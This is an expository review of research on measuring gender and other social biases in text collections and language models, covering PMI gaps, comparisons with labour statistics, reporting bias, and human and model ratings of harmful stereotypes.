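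Sentiment ratings do not distinguish facts from stereotypes, because a word has the same rating in the lexicon whomever it describes. "Chaste" counts as positive, although praising women for chastity holds them to a standard that writers seldom apply to men. The negative adjectives for women include "diabetic", "infected", "underweight" and "undernourished", and much of this group probably comes from medical books about mothers.

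Some surprising associations come from how the words are used. "Maternal" leans towards men, most likely because of the phrase "maternal uncle". People rate "effeminate" as highly feminine, but in these books it describes only men, since writers have little reason to call a woman effeminate.

Hoyle and colleagues took the 200 highest-ranked adjectives for each gender and sentiment and sorted them into 13 categories, such as body, feeling and mind. Comparing whole categories makes the results less sensitive to quirks of single words. Adjectives for women were more often about the body and about feelings. But the body category could include both "fertile" and "gorgeous", so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from biology and how much from writers' interest in women's looks. Overall sentiment hardly differed, and the only significant difference was that adjectives for men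 were more often neutral.

### A test dataset made from Wikipedia

The datasets that researchers use to test models for bias can be skewed themselves. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used PMI to check several of these datasets. In two, WinoBias and Winogender, every occupation has a PMI of zero with every pronoun, because the designers paired each occupation equally often with each pronoun.

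GAP, a set of 4,454 examples from English Wikipedia, has no such pairing. Each example contains a gendered pronoun and two names, and the system being tested must decide whether the pronoun refers to either of them. By design, feminine pronouns are nearly as common as masculine ones in GAP, whereas in Wikipedia's biographies masculine pronouns are about three times as common. The words around the pronouns still differ by gender. "Librarian" and "caretaker" each scored 1.62 with feminine pronouns, while "driver" scored 1.50 and "mechanic" 1.22 with masculine ones.

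Zhang and colleagues call this "stereotype leakage", but they chose the words beforehand from their own lists of male and female stereotypes. The lists included "librarian", which would have counted as a stereotype whether or not most librarians are women. "Pregnant" was not on the lists, so it could not appear in the results.

The scores are also too high for a division into two groups. PMI with a group cannot exceed the logarithm of 1 divided by the group's share, which is 1 bit for two groups of equal size. Even two unequal groups could not produce a score of 1.62 with one and 1.50 with the other. The audit must have defined its groups or its probabilities in some other way, perhaps by treating "she" and "her" as separate groups, so a reader cannot safely convert the scores into ratios. The identical scores for "librarian" and "caretaker" would make sense if both words appeared only with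 feminine pronouns, even if each appeared just once.

Zhang and colleagues warn that such associations may steer systems towards stereotyped answers. In GAP the risk seems small because the two names in each example belong to people of the same gender, so assuming that librarians are women does not help a system choose between two women.

### A blank beside a politician's name

For *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, Stańczak and colleagues collected the names and genders of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. They worked in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The English set has 206,493 men, 44,703 women and 66 people whom they grouped as non-binary.

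They gave each model a blank next to a name, as in "___ Narendra Modi", and recorded the most probable words for the blank. In some languages the blank came after the name. They avoided full sentences because the wording of a sentence can favour certain answers. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", and one of them is used for temporary states. They kept only adjectives and verbs, 20 of each per name in English, and reduced them to their dictionary forms so that Spanish adjectives would not match a politician's gender merely because of their endings.

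Eleven English models, all from 2018 to 2020, produced these scores:

| Word | PMI with women | PMI with men | PMI gap | Rate beside women's names compared with men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 | 3.9 | 49 times |
| divorced | 1.5 | −2.4 | 3.9 | 49 times |
| pregnant | 1.4 | −2.5 | 3.9 | 49 times |
| fragile | 1.7 | −2.0 | 3.7 | 40 times |
| translucent | 1.4 | −2.1 | 3.5 | 33 times |
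| beautiful | 1.5 | −1.4 | 2.9 | 18 times |
| bolshevik | −3.1 | 0.1 | −3.2 | 1/25 |
| capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 | −3.6 | 1/37 |

The last two columns follow from the published scores. The paper does not give the base of its logarithms, but the scores are consistent with natural logarithms. Stańczak and colleagues also list "hysterical" among the words for women and "fascist" among those for men, but give no PMI for either.

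"Pregnant", "divorced" and "blonde" have the same gap. The gap for "pregnant" reflects biology. The gap for "divorced" might reflect these women's lives, or it might reflect how often writers mention a woman's marriage where they would leave out a man's. Both sexes can be blonde, so that gap probably has a good deal to do with writers' attention to women's hair.

The association between "Bolshevik" and men's names may only reflect history, since the names belong to real politicians and the leading Bolsheviks were nearly all men. Stańczak and colleagues accept that the words can reflect how particular politicians are perceived and how much people discuss them, but they think the general trends are still about gender. They also looked separately at the best-known politicians, at those from countries where the language is official, and at those born before and after the baby boom, and found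 no significant patterns. These checks don't show whether the association with any single word is fair. For "divorced", that would take the politicians' marital records, which the study did not collect.

"Translucent" fits none of the four sources, since people don't describe politicians that way. The women's lists also contain "stormy", "misty" and "bella", which are all women's first names. Given only a blank and a name, a model may have supplied another name instead of a description. The filter kept such words because it accepted any word that appears as an adjective or verb in a collection of parsed sentences. It also kept "couple", "women" and "agriculture" on the lists of adjectives.

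PMI scores can be very high for a very small group, such as the 66 non-binary politicians. "Smaller" had a PMI of 5.8 with this group and "militant" 5.7, far above any score for women or men. A word that a model produced 12 times in all, once beside a non-binary politician's name, would score about 5.8. Stańczak and colleagues found no pattern in these words and attributed this to the lack of data.

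They did find an asymmetry between women and men. In their reading, models also describe women with the words typical of male politicians, but use words such as "divorced" and "beautiful" mostly for women. Part of the evidence comes from a model they adapted from Hoyle and colleagues, in which the highest-ranked adjectives have deviations of about 3 for women and about 1 to 1.5 for men.

Group size explains some of this difference. Because men make up 82% of the names, a word's PMI with men can be at most 0.2, which is the score "capitalist" gets. The PMI gap has no such cap, and by that measure "capitalist" is nearly as lopsided as "fragile". Even so, 13 of the 15 adjectives with the largest gaps lean towards women, so group size may not explain all of the difference.

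### Sentiment and the Spanish lists

In English, the words most typical of male politicians were more often negative than those most typical of female politicians. Stańczak and colleagues suspect that this was due to a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved". In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, women did not have this advantage. Larger models were not clearly more skewed than smaller ones.

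A surplus of positive words about women is weak evidence that they are treated fairly. Marjanovic and colleagues, who studied 10 million Reddit comments about politicians, treat seemingly positive sentiment towards women as a possible form of benevolent sexism.

Negative adjectives for male politicians were more often about emotions, such as "angry", than those for female politicians, and positive ones were more often about the mind, such as "intelligent". The result for positive adjectives matches a familiar stereotype, but the result for negative ones conflicts with the idea that women are the emotional sex. Hoyle and colleagues had found neither tendency in books.

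The 2021 version of the politicians study lists the Spanish word "embarazado" ("pregnant", in its dictionary form) among the positive words for women, while the published 2023 version lists it as neutral. Two column headings in the 2021 version seem to be swapped, since it also lists "excelente" (excellent) and "extraordinario" (extraordinary) as neutral words for men. The scores are the same in both versions. In English, "pregnant" is on both the positive and neutral lists for women, with nearly equal scores.

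The rest of the Spanish list doesn't fit any stereotype well. The positive words for women include "brillante" (brilliant) and "activo" (active), and the negative ones include "asesino" (murderer). "Paciente" (patient) is among the positive words for both genders. "Fundadora" (founder) and "protegida" (protected) still have their feminine endings, so grammar probably explains part of their link with women.

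### Stories by chat models in German

In the politicians study, a word may be linked to a person because it is true of them. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* mostly rules out this explanation by having models write about fictional people. The models respond to 5,992 prompts by writing a short story or continuing a sentence such as "[P] is often described as", where [P] is a common German first name, a relational term or an occupation in its male or female form. Both genders get the same occupations, so a difference in the stories cannot come from giving the men different jobs.

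The researchers removed very common words and gendered endings, then computed the PMI gap of the remaining words, using a version of the measure that Bordia and Bowman adapted from an earlier one in 2019. Across eight models, football words such as "goal" and "club" were more strongly associated with men, while "boutique", "fashion industry", "painting" and "brush stroke" were more strongly associated with women. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, which are small systems from 2024 and now several generations old.

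No real person's biography can justify associating "football" with men here, but a difference between groups might, if more German men than women play the game. The word is not demeaning either. The study adopts a definition of social bias that requires differences to arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". Whether the football words meet this definition depends on why they are associated with men, which the score does not measure.

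To see how much of the skew might be due to chance, the researchers split the stories about women at random into two halves and computed the same score between the halves. They did the same for men. Scores between women and men were spread more widely than scores between random halves, so gender affected the text. The difference was small, and part of it may come from gendered word endings that the clean-up missed. Names such as "Greta" and "Muhamed" also distorted the scores by prompting references to famous people, which then counted as words about women or men in general.

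The study also ran the test in reverse, giving the models a stereotyped trait or job, such as work on a building site, and checking the gender of the person they described. Depending on the model, 58% to 68% of the descriptions with a clear gender matched the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%.

These percentages need to be compared with a baseline, for the same reason that PMI divides by a baseline. When a prompt contained no stereotype, Claude 3 Haiku described a woman 93% of the time and Mistral's Nemo described a man 72% of the time. A model that nearly always writes about women will match most female stereotypes, whatever it has learned about them. The rare cases in which it describes a man are more informative. When Claude 3 Haiku described a man in response to a stereotyped prompt, the stereotype was male in 79% of cases.

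German grammar also had an influence. Some prompts asked for "eine Person", which is grammatically feminine, and others for "einen Menschen", which is masculine, although both expressions can refer to anyone. When the prompt contained no stereotype, three of the models chose the gender that matched the grammar about 80% of the time. Some of a model's apparent preference for women or men may therefore come from the grammatical gender of the words in the prompt.

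### How the researchers sort the words

Most of these researchers distinguish harmless associations from harmful ones when they comment on their results. Hoyle and colleagues expect "Baltimorean" to describe men and women equally often. They call the skew of "pregnant" toward women benign because women bear children. They give "brilliant" as a more pernicious case, citing an earlier study of teaching evaluations that found the word less often in descriptions of female professors than of male ones.

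The 2021 version of the politicians study defines bias as a significant difference in a model's output that follows a social category such as gender, whether or not the difference is harmful. The published version keeps this definition and gives "pregnant" as a harmless case and "fragile" as one that might do harm. Stańczak's thesis, which includes the study as a chapter, opens with a narrower definition of gender bias as "a form of systematic negative treatment". Under that definition, the skew of "pregnant" toward women hardly counts as bias.

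A cut-off score could not implement the narrower definition. "Pregnant" has a gap of 3.9 and "fragile" has a gap of 3.7, so any cut-off low enough to include "fragile" would also include "pregnant".

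## Comparing associations with real-world statistics

Researchers can check a word's gender association against official figures, for example by comparing the share of nurses who are women in a government survey with the gender skew of "nurse" in a corpus or a model. If the two match, the association appears to reflect a fact about the workforce; otherwise, something has distorted it. In practice, the comparison is quite informative about jobs in general, less so about any one job, and of almost no use for words like "fragile".

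### Jobs, first names and rated words

*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares the PMI gap with three sets of outside data. For 44 occupations, Valentini and colleagues took the percentage of women in each from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2015. For 50 androgynous first names, they took the percentage of bearers who were women from the 1990 US census. The third set contains about 4,650 ordinary words that people at the University of Glasgow had rated from very feminine to very masculine. The researchers computed the gaps on the 2014 English Wikipedia and on 2.4 billion words of film and television subtitles, and obtained these correlations:

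| PMI gap compared with | Wikipedia | Subtitles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's share of each occupation | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Women's share of each first name | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Human ratings of words | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The figures are Pearson's *r*, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. That share is 0.69², or about 48%, for occupations on Wikipedia and 25% for the rated words. Giving less weight to imprecise gaps raised the correlations for occupations to 0.79 and 0.81, so noise probably explains part of the mismatch.

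The names are the cleanest test, because the only thing that could link an androgynous name with women in a text is that women have that name. The Glasgow ratings record which words people associate with each sex, not real-world statistics, so the associations in a text can match the ratings and still be false.

The occupations fall in between. The paper says its results capture "gender gaps of the real world" and also that they correlate with stereotypes. Either description could fit, because stereotypes about who does which job mostly follow who actually does it. A measure that tracked only the stereotypes would therefore still correlate with the labour statistics.

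### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of the associations are accurate, or that any of them is. Suppose women hold 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the posts in five jobs, and a collection of stories gives them 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. The correlation is 1, even though women's share of every job in the stories is half the real figure and men are the majority in all five. Pearson's *r* stays the same when every value in a list is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. It also summarises the whole list, so one badly distorted job among 44 may barely change it.

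To compare a word's PMI gap with a real-world statistic, a researcher has to put both on the same scale. According to the WHO, 85% of nurses worldwide are women. There are about as many women as men in the world, so a woman is roughly 85/15, or 5.7, times as likely as a man to be a nurse. If text mirrored the workforce, the PMI gap for "nurse" would be log₂ 5.7, or 2.5 bits. The gap on Wikipedia is 1.90 bits, so by this standard the association between nursing and women is weaker on Wikipedia than in the workforce.

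That result is odd if the gap for "nurse" is a sign of stereotyping, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia's editors play down female nurses. Mentioning a male patient or doctor within ten words of "nurse" shifts the gap towards men, as does the phrase "male nurse". An encyclopedia also covers other periods, when the workforce was different.

### Why text over-reports the unusual

Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) compares how often people write about events with how often those events happen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, but phrases for plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as phrases for motorcycle crashes.

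Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons. Writers leave out what readers can work out for themselves, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Writers also favour what people care about. Pregnancy, one of the paper's examples, gets mentioned because it matters, while a scratch on the left bicep goes unmentioned even though it may be rarer.

Over-reporting does not distort the PMI gap if it is the same for both sexes, because a common factor cancels. The trouble comes when writers mention the same thing more often for one sex. Let *t* be the share of a group for whom a word is true, and *r* the share of those true cases that writers mention. If nobody uses the word falsely, its rate in descriptions of the group is *t* times *r*, and the gap splits into two parts:

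$$\mathrm{gap}(w)=\log_2\frac{t_f}{t_m}+\log_2\frac{r_f}{r_m}$$

The first part is the real difference between women and men, and the second is the difference in reporting. Suppose 20% of both female and male politicians have divorced, and biographers mention it for half of the divorced women but only a tenth of the divorced men. The first part is zero and the second is log₂ 5, so "divorced" has a gap of about 2.3 bits even though the divorce rates are equal.

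Word counts give only the sum of two parts of an association, the part that reflects real-world differences between genders and the part that does not. A statistic can supply the first part, and subtracting it from the total gives the second. This is the strongest argument for using official figures. But the statistic has to cover the same people as the text, so a national divorce rate would not work for text about politicians.

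A model that learns from such text might reproduce its distortions or learn to correct them. Results on topics other than gender are mixed. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom state, and found that very large models overcame some of the distortion. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined models that learn from images with captions. Only about 0.1% of the captions in one huge collection described where things were in relation to each other, and neither more data nor larger models made up for the omission. Colours may be easier because a model can pick them up from scattered hints. Neither study tested whether a model can tell that biographers mention women's divorces more often than men's.

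### Parity or reality as the zero point

Even with a perfect statistic, a researcher must decide whether to use it as the zero point. Suppose 87% of a country's nurses are women, and a model that writes stories about nurses makes 60% of them women. Suppose also that 75% of all the characters the model writes, in every job, are women. Dividing the odds of a female nurse in the stories (60 to 40, or 1.5) by the odds at each zero point, and taking the logarithm, gives three different results:

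| Zero point | Women's share at zero | Score of the model's nurses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 50% | +0.58 bits, towards women |
| The workforce | 87% | −2.16 bits, towards men |
| The model's characters as a whole | 75% | −1 bit, towards men |

Women make up more than half of the nurses in the output, but a smaller share than in the real world. Someone who wants parity would therefore ask for fewer female nurses, while someone who wants realism would ask for more.

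The third row is the PMI gap, which is zero when a job has the same mix of women and men as the whole sample. It therefore cannot detect when a model overrepresents women, or men, equally in every job, a limitation that matters for current models.

### More women in the same order

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a character with a given job. They requested the character's full name and did not mention gender. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 in all. A program inferred the characters' gender from their names and was right for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories the researchers labelled by hand.

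The comparison used two baselines. One was the share of men in each job in the US labour statistics for 2023. The other was ratings, published by Kennison and Trofe in 2003, of how male or female people think each job is.

In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while only five had at least 80% men. In every model's stories, men's share of characters was below the labour statistics, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average, and further below the ratings. Some jobs that are neutral or slightly male in the baselines, such as lawyer, were mostly female in the stories.

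The models' rankings of jobs from most female to most male still resembled those from the labour statistics and the human ratings. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.54 with the labour statistics, which means that about 77% of pairs were in the same order, and 0.57 with the human ratings. For all ten models, tau was higher with the ratings than with the statistics, by 0.03 to 0.12, and the researchers conclude that models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the labour market.

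That conclusion is plausible, but the difference is small and the two baselines are not equally precise. For example, the ratings include "writer" and "author" as separate jobs, while the labour statistics give one figure for both. A coarser baseline would match the models less closely even if they had learned only from the labour market.

The result is a real example of high correlation without accuracy. Calculating PMI gaps on these stories would remove the general surplus of women and leave only the stereotyped order of the jobs. Total counts of women and men would show the surplus but not that order.

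### A test of "deviation bias"

Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, measure bias against two baselines. "Stereotype bias" is a difference between the groups in a model's output, so it is zero when the model treats the groups equally. "Deviation bias" is a difference between the output and the real population, so it is zero when the two match.

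The researchers asked four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, for 200-word descriptions of people. Some prompts gave the person's gender, ethnicity or generation, and others gave only a first name that suggested it. Each model also had to list the person's politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class. For every group, the researchers compared these answers with US surveys from organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center. The deviation score is the proportion of comparisons with a statistically significant difference.

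A model can treat groups almost equally and still misrepresent them. When the prompt gave only a name, GPT-4o mini described 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women as liberal. Its stereotype score was 0.007, almost perfect parity, since 0 means no difference between groups. Its deviation score, which compares the model's output with real-world statistics, was 0.889, close to the worst possible, because hardly any group in the United States is nearly all liberal.

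The pattern was different for religion, where the same model made 53.6% of the men and 86.4% of the women Christian. The men's figure was below the US figure and the women's was above it, so the model exaggerated the difference between the sexes.

The deviation score counts significant results, so a weakness is that it depends on how much text the researchers collect. They had 500 descriptions of each gender from the prompts with names but 50 of each ethnic group or generation. If the true share is 50%, a test on 500 descriptions can detect a deviation of about 4 percentage points, while with 50 descriptions the deviation must be about 14 points. The score would therefore rise if the researchers asked the same model for more descriptions. Wang and colleagues also report the size of each deviation, which is a better guide.

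They left occupations out of the deviation test because the real distributions were hard to obtain.

### How the skew changes during training

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* suggests that the surplus of women comes from the later stages of a chat model's training. Its evidence is that GPT-2 XL, which lacks those stages, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text.

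Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a cleaner test on OLMo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy after every stage. They took four copies of the version with 7 billion parameters:

1. the base model
2. the model after fine-tuning on example answers
3. the model after training on pairs of better and worse answers
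4. the model after training on tasks that a program can check

Each copy wrote about fictional workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that did not specify gender, for a total of 9,600 narratives. A second model inferred each worker's gender from the narrative. It was correct for 90.5% of a separate set of narratives whose prompts had stated the gender. The baseline was US labour statistics for 2025, which the researchers treat as a reference point, not a target.

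The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first of the later training stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of women from 50% to 76%, but from 5% to only 14%. A model can therefore write more women in every occupation and still make most carpenters men. The odds of a woman were 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists, and 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists.

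The first increase is better established than the later ones. The 95% intervals for the three stages overlap widely, from 1.72 to 3.11 for the first and from 2.14 to 4.62 for the last. Some of the first increase may also come from the prompts, because the researchers had to word them differently for the base model, which cannot follow instructions.

The base model already wrote about a higher share of women than the workforce contains in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. For OLMo 3, at least, the later training stages therefore enlarged an existing surplus. Counting words in the example answers would not have predicted the increase, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

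### Other countries and other languages

US statistics are a poor baseline for a model that people use in Lagos or Delhi, and many countries have no comparable figures. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, made their own baseline by asking 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. The answers were perceptions, so the researchers checked the ones about jobs against official figures where they could.

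The correlation was 0.95 for the United States, although only 30 Americans took part. For India it was 0.42 overall but 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer. The mismatch was in informal work such as farming and handicrafts, where official surveys are known to undercount women, so the official figures may be the distorted ones. No comparable figures existed for Kenya or Nigeria.

The researchers then tested eight models in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. When they asked who usually does a job, the five general-purpose models agreed well with the local survey (average correlation 0.81). When they asked the same models for a script for a video, film or podcast about someone doing the job, the average male share across the 22 roles rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the scripts. The 44% figure depends on how one converts answers such as "most often men" into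 percentages, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

The size of the shift depended heavily on language. In English, the shift was small and not significant for the three countries outside the United States. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, about twice as large in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. One Kenyan model, UlizaLlama3, leaned towards women instead. Its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers.

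A shift toward men seems to contradict the surplus of women in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the roles, the nationalities and languages in the prompts, and how each study identified gender. If they are right, a model has no single occupational skew that a statistic could correct, because the skew depends on what the user asks for and in which language.

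Correcting the scripts requires choosing a zero point, either balanced representation or the country's actual demographics. Asking GPT-5.1 for balanced representation lowered the correlation between its scripts and the local surveys from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking models to match the actual demographics brought no reliable improvement, even though they could report those demographics when asked directly.

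A user's location may also affect the gender a model gives its characters. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), ChatGPT wrote 360 stories about people at work in response to gender-neutral prompts, and 172 of the protagonists were women, a split that chance could easily produce. But six out of ten civil engineers were women when the researchers used the system from Germany, and none out of ten were when they used it from India. This is weak evidence of an effect, because there were only ten such stories per country and the job was picked out afterwards for having the largest difference.

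### Words with no official figure

Even for jobs, researchers often have to substitute an available statistic for the right one. Gadhia and colleagues had to match "entrepreneur" with a leftover category of managers, and "teacher" with everyone in education, training and libraries. The text and the statistics can also come from different years. Valentini and colleagues compared an encyclopedia from 2014 with a census from 1990, and a name can change from mostly male to mostly female in less than 24 years.

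Most trait words have no matching real-world statistic. Official records could supply a figure for "divorced" or "pregnant", and a researcher could count people with blonde hair. But no agency counts fragile or beautiful people, and there is no agreed test for who qualifies. IQ can be measured, but whether a speaker calls someone "intelligent" also depends on whom the speaker compares them with and what the speaker admires. For such words the real difference between women and men, the first part of the gap, is unknown, so it cannot be subtracted to find how much of the gap comes from the writers.

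## Asking people which associations are harmful

Official statistics can show whether an association is accurate, but not whether anyone objects to it. Researchers can find that out by asking people. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found associations in stories by language models, then asked people whether each one was harmful and, as a separate question, whether it was frequent in reality.

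### From stories to associations

Each prompt in the study fixed one attribute of the main character, such as "woman" or "low income", and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and made up the rest of the character's life. With 79 attribute values in 19 categories and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language. The 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories in total across 10 languages. The study appeared in May 2026 and included models that were recent at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

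Three smaller models read each story and recorded the character's other attributes by majority vote. In a hand check of 30 stories, they recorded a wrong value in 4.8% of cases, and in another 8.7% they missed a value that a person could infer.

The researchers then used Fisher's exact test to look for links between attributes. The test gives the probability of counts at least as lopsided as the observed ones if two attributes were unrelated. They first tested whole categories, such as gender and job, and kept those with a link of at least medium strength. Within these, they tested individual pairs, such as "woman" and "administrative work", and kept the significant ones with a lift of at least 2, which is a PMI of 1 bit. Across all languages combined, 784 associations passed in at least one model.

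The lift threshold excludes many associations with gender, because a large group cannot have a high lift. GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women, and at that share the highest possible lift is 1.67. Of the 118 associations that people later judged harmful, only nine involve a character's gender, and five of those concern non-binary people.

Le Jeune and colleagues dropped the threshold when they compared languages, and more of the gender associations that people had rated as harmful then appeared. Characters who were disabled (lift 1.6) or on low incomes (1.9) were more often women, and men more often worked in science and technology (1.8). A PMI cut-off can therefore exclude associations that people consider harmful.

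### Two questions about each association

The 247 raters all lived in the United Kingdom, and half were women. Each read 50 associations as plain sentences, for example that low-income characters had only a basic education more often than other characters. For each association, they rated on a five-point scale whether it "reinforces a harmful stereotype", which the instructions defined as a widely held belief that could contribute to prejudice, discrimination or unfair treatment. They also said whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data, answering yes, no or "I don't know".

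Each association received about eight ratings. The researchers called it harmful if the median was 4 ("agree") or higher, and benign otherwise. By this rule 118 of the 784 were harmful and 666 benign. All four combinations of the two answers occurred (mean harm ratings in brackets):

| | Frequent | Not frequent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Women in administrative jobs (3.9); people on low incomes with only a basic education (3.9) | Jewish people in business, finance or law (3.9) |
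| Benign | Children who are students (1.1); retired people aged 65 or over (1.8) | Retired people who worked in agriculture (1.6) |

The preprint lists the frequency votes for the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings among the harmful ones and the 50 with the lowest ratings overall. Counting them gives:

| | Frequent | Not frequent | No majority, or "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
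| 50 most harmful | 26 | 18 | 6 |
| 50 least harmful | 29 | 13 | 8 |

Raters judged about half of each group frequent, so they evidently did not think a factual basis makes an association harmless. In their summary of the study, Le Jeune and colleagues call harm and realism independent. They argue that repeatedly portraying poor characters as poorly educated can reinforce class stigma even if income and education are correlated in reality.

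The instructions may have encouraged this result, because raters read that the two questions were independent and that a frequent pattern can still reinforce a harmful stereotype. In one of the examples, they also read that linking basic education with conservative politics "could be seen as reinforcing a harmful stereotype", and this association ended up among the 118.

The frequency votes also reflect people's beliefs about frequency, not measured rates. A majority thought illiteracy was frequent among farm workers, but not among people on low incomes. Moral disapproval may affect such answers too. In a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, which *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated with two language models, participants read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, then judged a person who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor.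 Of the human participants, 93% thought the two were equally likely to be doctors, and they rated the speaker as both inaccurate and unfair. Their answer is defensible, since performing surgery is strong evidence of being a doctor. But if people tend to call a statement inaccurate because they find it unfair, some of the "not frequent" votes on Jewish people and finance may express disapproval.

### How precise the ratings are

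Ratings of the same association typically had a standard deviation of about one point, so an average of eight ratings has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points. The association of city dwellers with not having children scored 4.3 for harm and that of Jewish people with finance scored 3.9, a difference well within the error. The top of a list based on so few ratings will include some associations by chance, as happens with rare words in a list sorted by PMI.

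The median rule also produces some odd classifications. The link between living in the countryside and being retired counts as harmful, although its mean rating is 2.9, below the middle of the scale. Seven ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1, for example, would have a mean of 2.9 but a median of 4. Associations with a neutral median rating count as benign. For some of the comparisons between languages, the researchers used a stricter rule that counts only associations with a median of 2 or lower as benign and excludes those in the middle.

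A more serious problem is that raters never saw the stories. They rated the link between Christianity and basic education 4.2 for harm, presumably thinking of Christians in general. In the English stories, however, 46% of the Christian characters came from Latin America, 78% had low incomes and nearly half were immigrants. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that the harmful traits belong to the models' portrayal of poor Latin American immigrants, which the label "Christian" triggers. Raters who had read the stories might therefore have objected to something quite different.

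Other researchers have had people judge the texts themselves. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) collected detailed annotations of 5,000 AI-generated English texts for harms relating to gender and sexuality, including stereotyping and demeaning language. This method keeps the context but makes patterns across texts hard to see. A single story about a female secretary may be unobjectionable, and a tendency to make secretaries female becomes visible only over hundreds of stories.

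### Models as raters of harm

Le Jeune and colleagues gave the same two questions to the 23 models that had written the stories. The models' average harm ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the human averages, so the two ranked the associations in a moderately similar order. Individual models' ratings correlated less strongly, with Pearson correlations from 0.46 to 0.59, compared with 0.64 for the average of all the models.

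Noise in the human ratings explains part of the mismatch. With about eight raters per association, roughly a third of the variation in the average ratings is due to chance, so even a perfect predictor of what people think would have a correlation of only about 0.8 with those averages.

By the study's other measure, models and people agreed on whether an association was harmful or benign in 77% of cases. But people rated 85% of the 784 associations benign, so a model that called every one benign would have scored higher.

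Models rated gender associations as more harmful than people did, by 0.12 points on the five-point scale. In nine other categories, including age, income, education and religion, their ratings were 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people's. The researchers suggest that safety training has concentrated on gender and neglected social class. The study doesn't test this explanation, and a different panel of people might have rated the gender associations as more harmful.

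Every model wrote associations that it also rated as harmful. In a smaller test, an instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations from 393 to 327 (17%) and the number of harmful ones from 94 to 81 (14%), so it did not reduce harmful associations proportionally more than others.

### Stereotypes people mind and stereotypes they don't

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked why people object to an association. They showed 80 participants the names of everyday objects that image-recognition software can label and asked whether each object was stereotypically linked with women, men or neither. Only 13 of the 80 objects were called stereotypical by more than half of the participants. Nobody called "keyboard" stereotypical, though earlier researchers had treated its link with men as a stereotype.

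Participants who recognised a stereotype also said whether it was harmful. Of 20 people asked about hair dryers, 17 linked them with women, compared with 12 of 23 for ovens. Yet among the objects linked with women, participants rated the stereotype about ovens as the most harmful and the one about hair dryers as the least. The number of people who recognise a stereotype is therefore a poor guide to how harmful they consider it.

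Their reasons help explain the difference. Of the explanations that did more than repeat that the object was a stereotype, 40% were that the association implies what people should not do, for example by making others look down on a man who cooks dinner. Another 26% were that it implies what people should do, and 13% mentioned a negative trait. Associating women with ovens suggests that they have a duty to cook, but there is no similar duty associated with hair dryers. By the same reasoning, associating women with the word "loving" could be harmful, although the word is a compliment.

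The researchers then showed other participants mock search results with errors, such as a photo of a woman in the results for "oven". Errors that matched a stereotype made people feel worse than other errors, and the effect was larger for women than for men. These errors caused hardly any immediate change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The StereoTales raters had to judge whether an association could contribute to prejudice. This experiment gives little support to the idea that brief exposure does so, but it can't rule out an effect of years of exposure.

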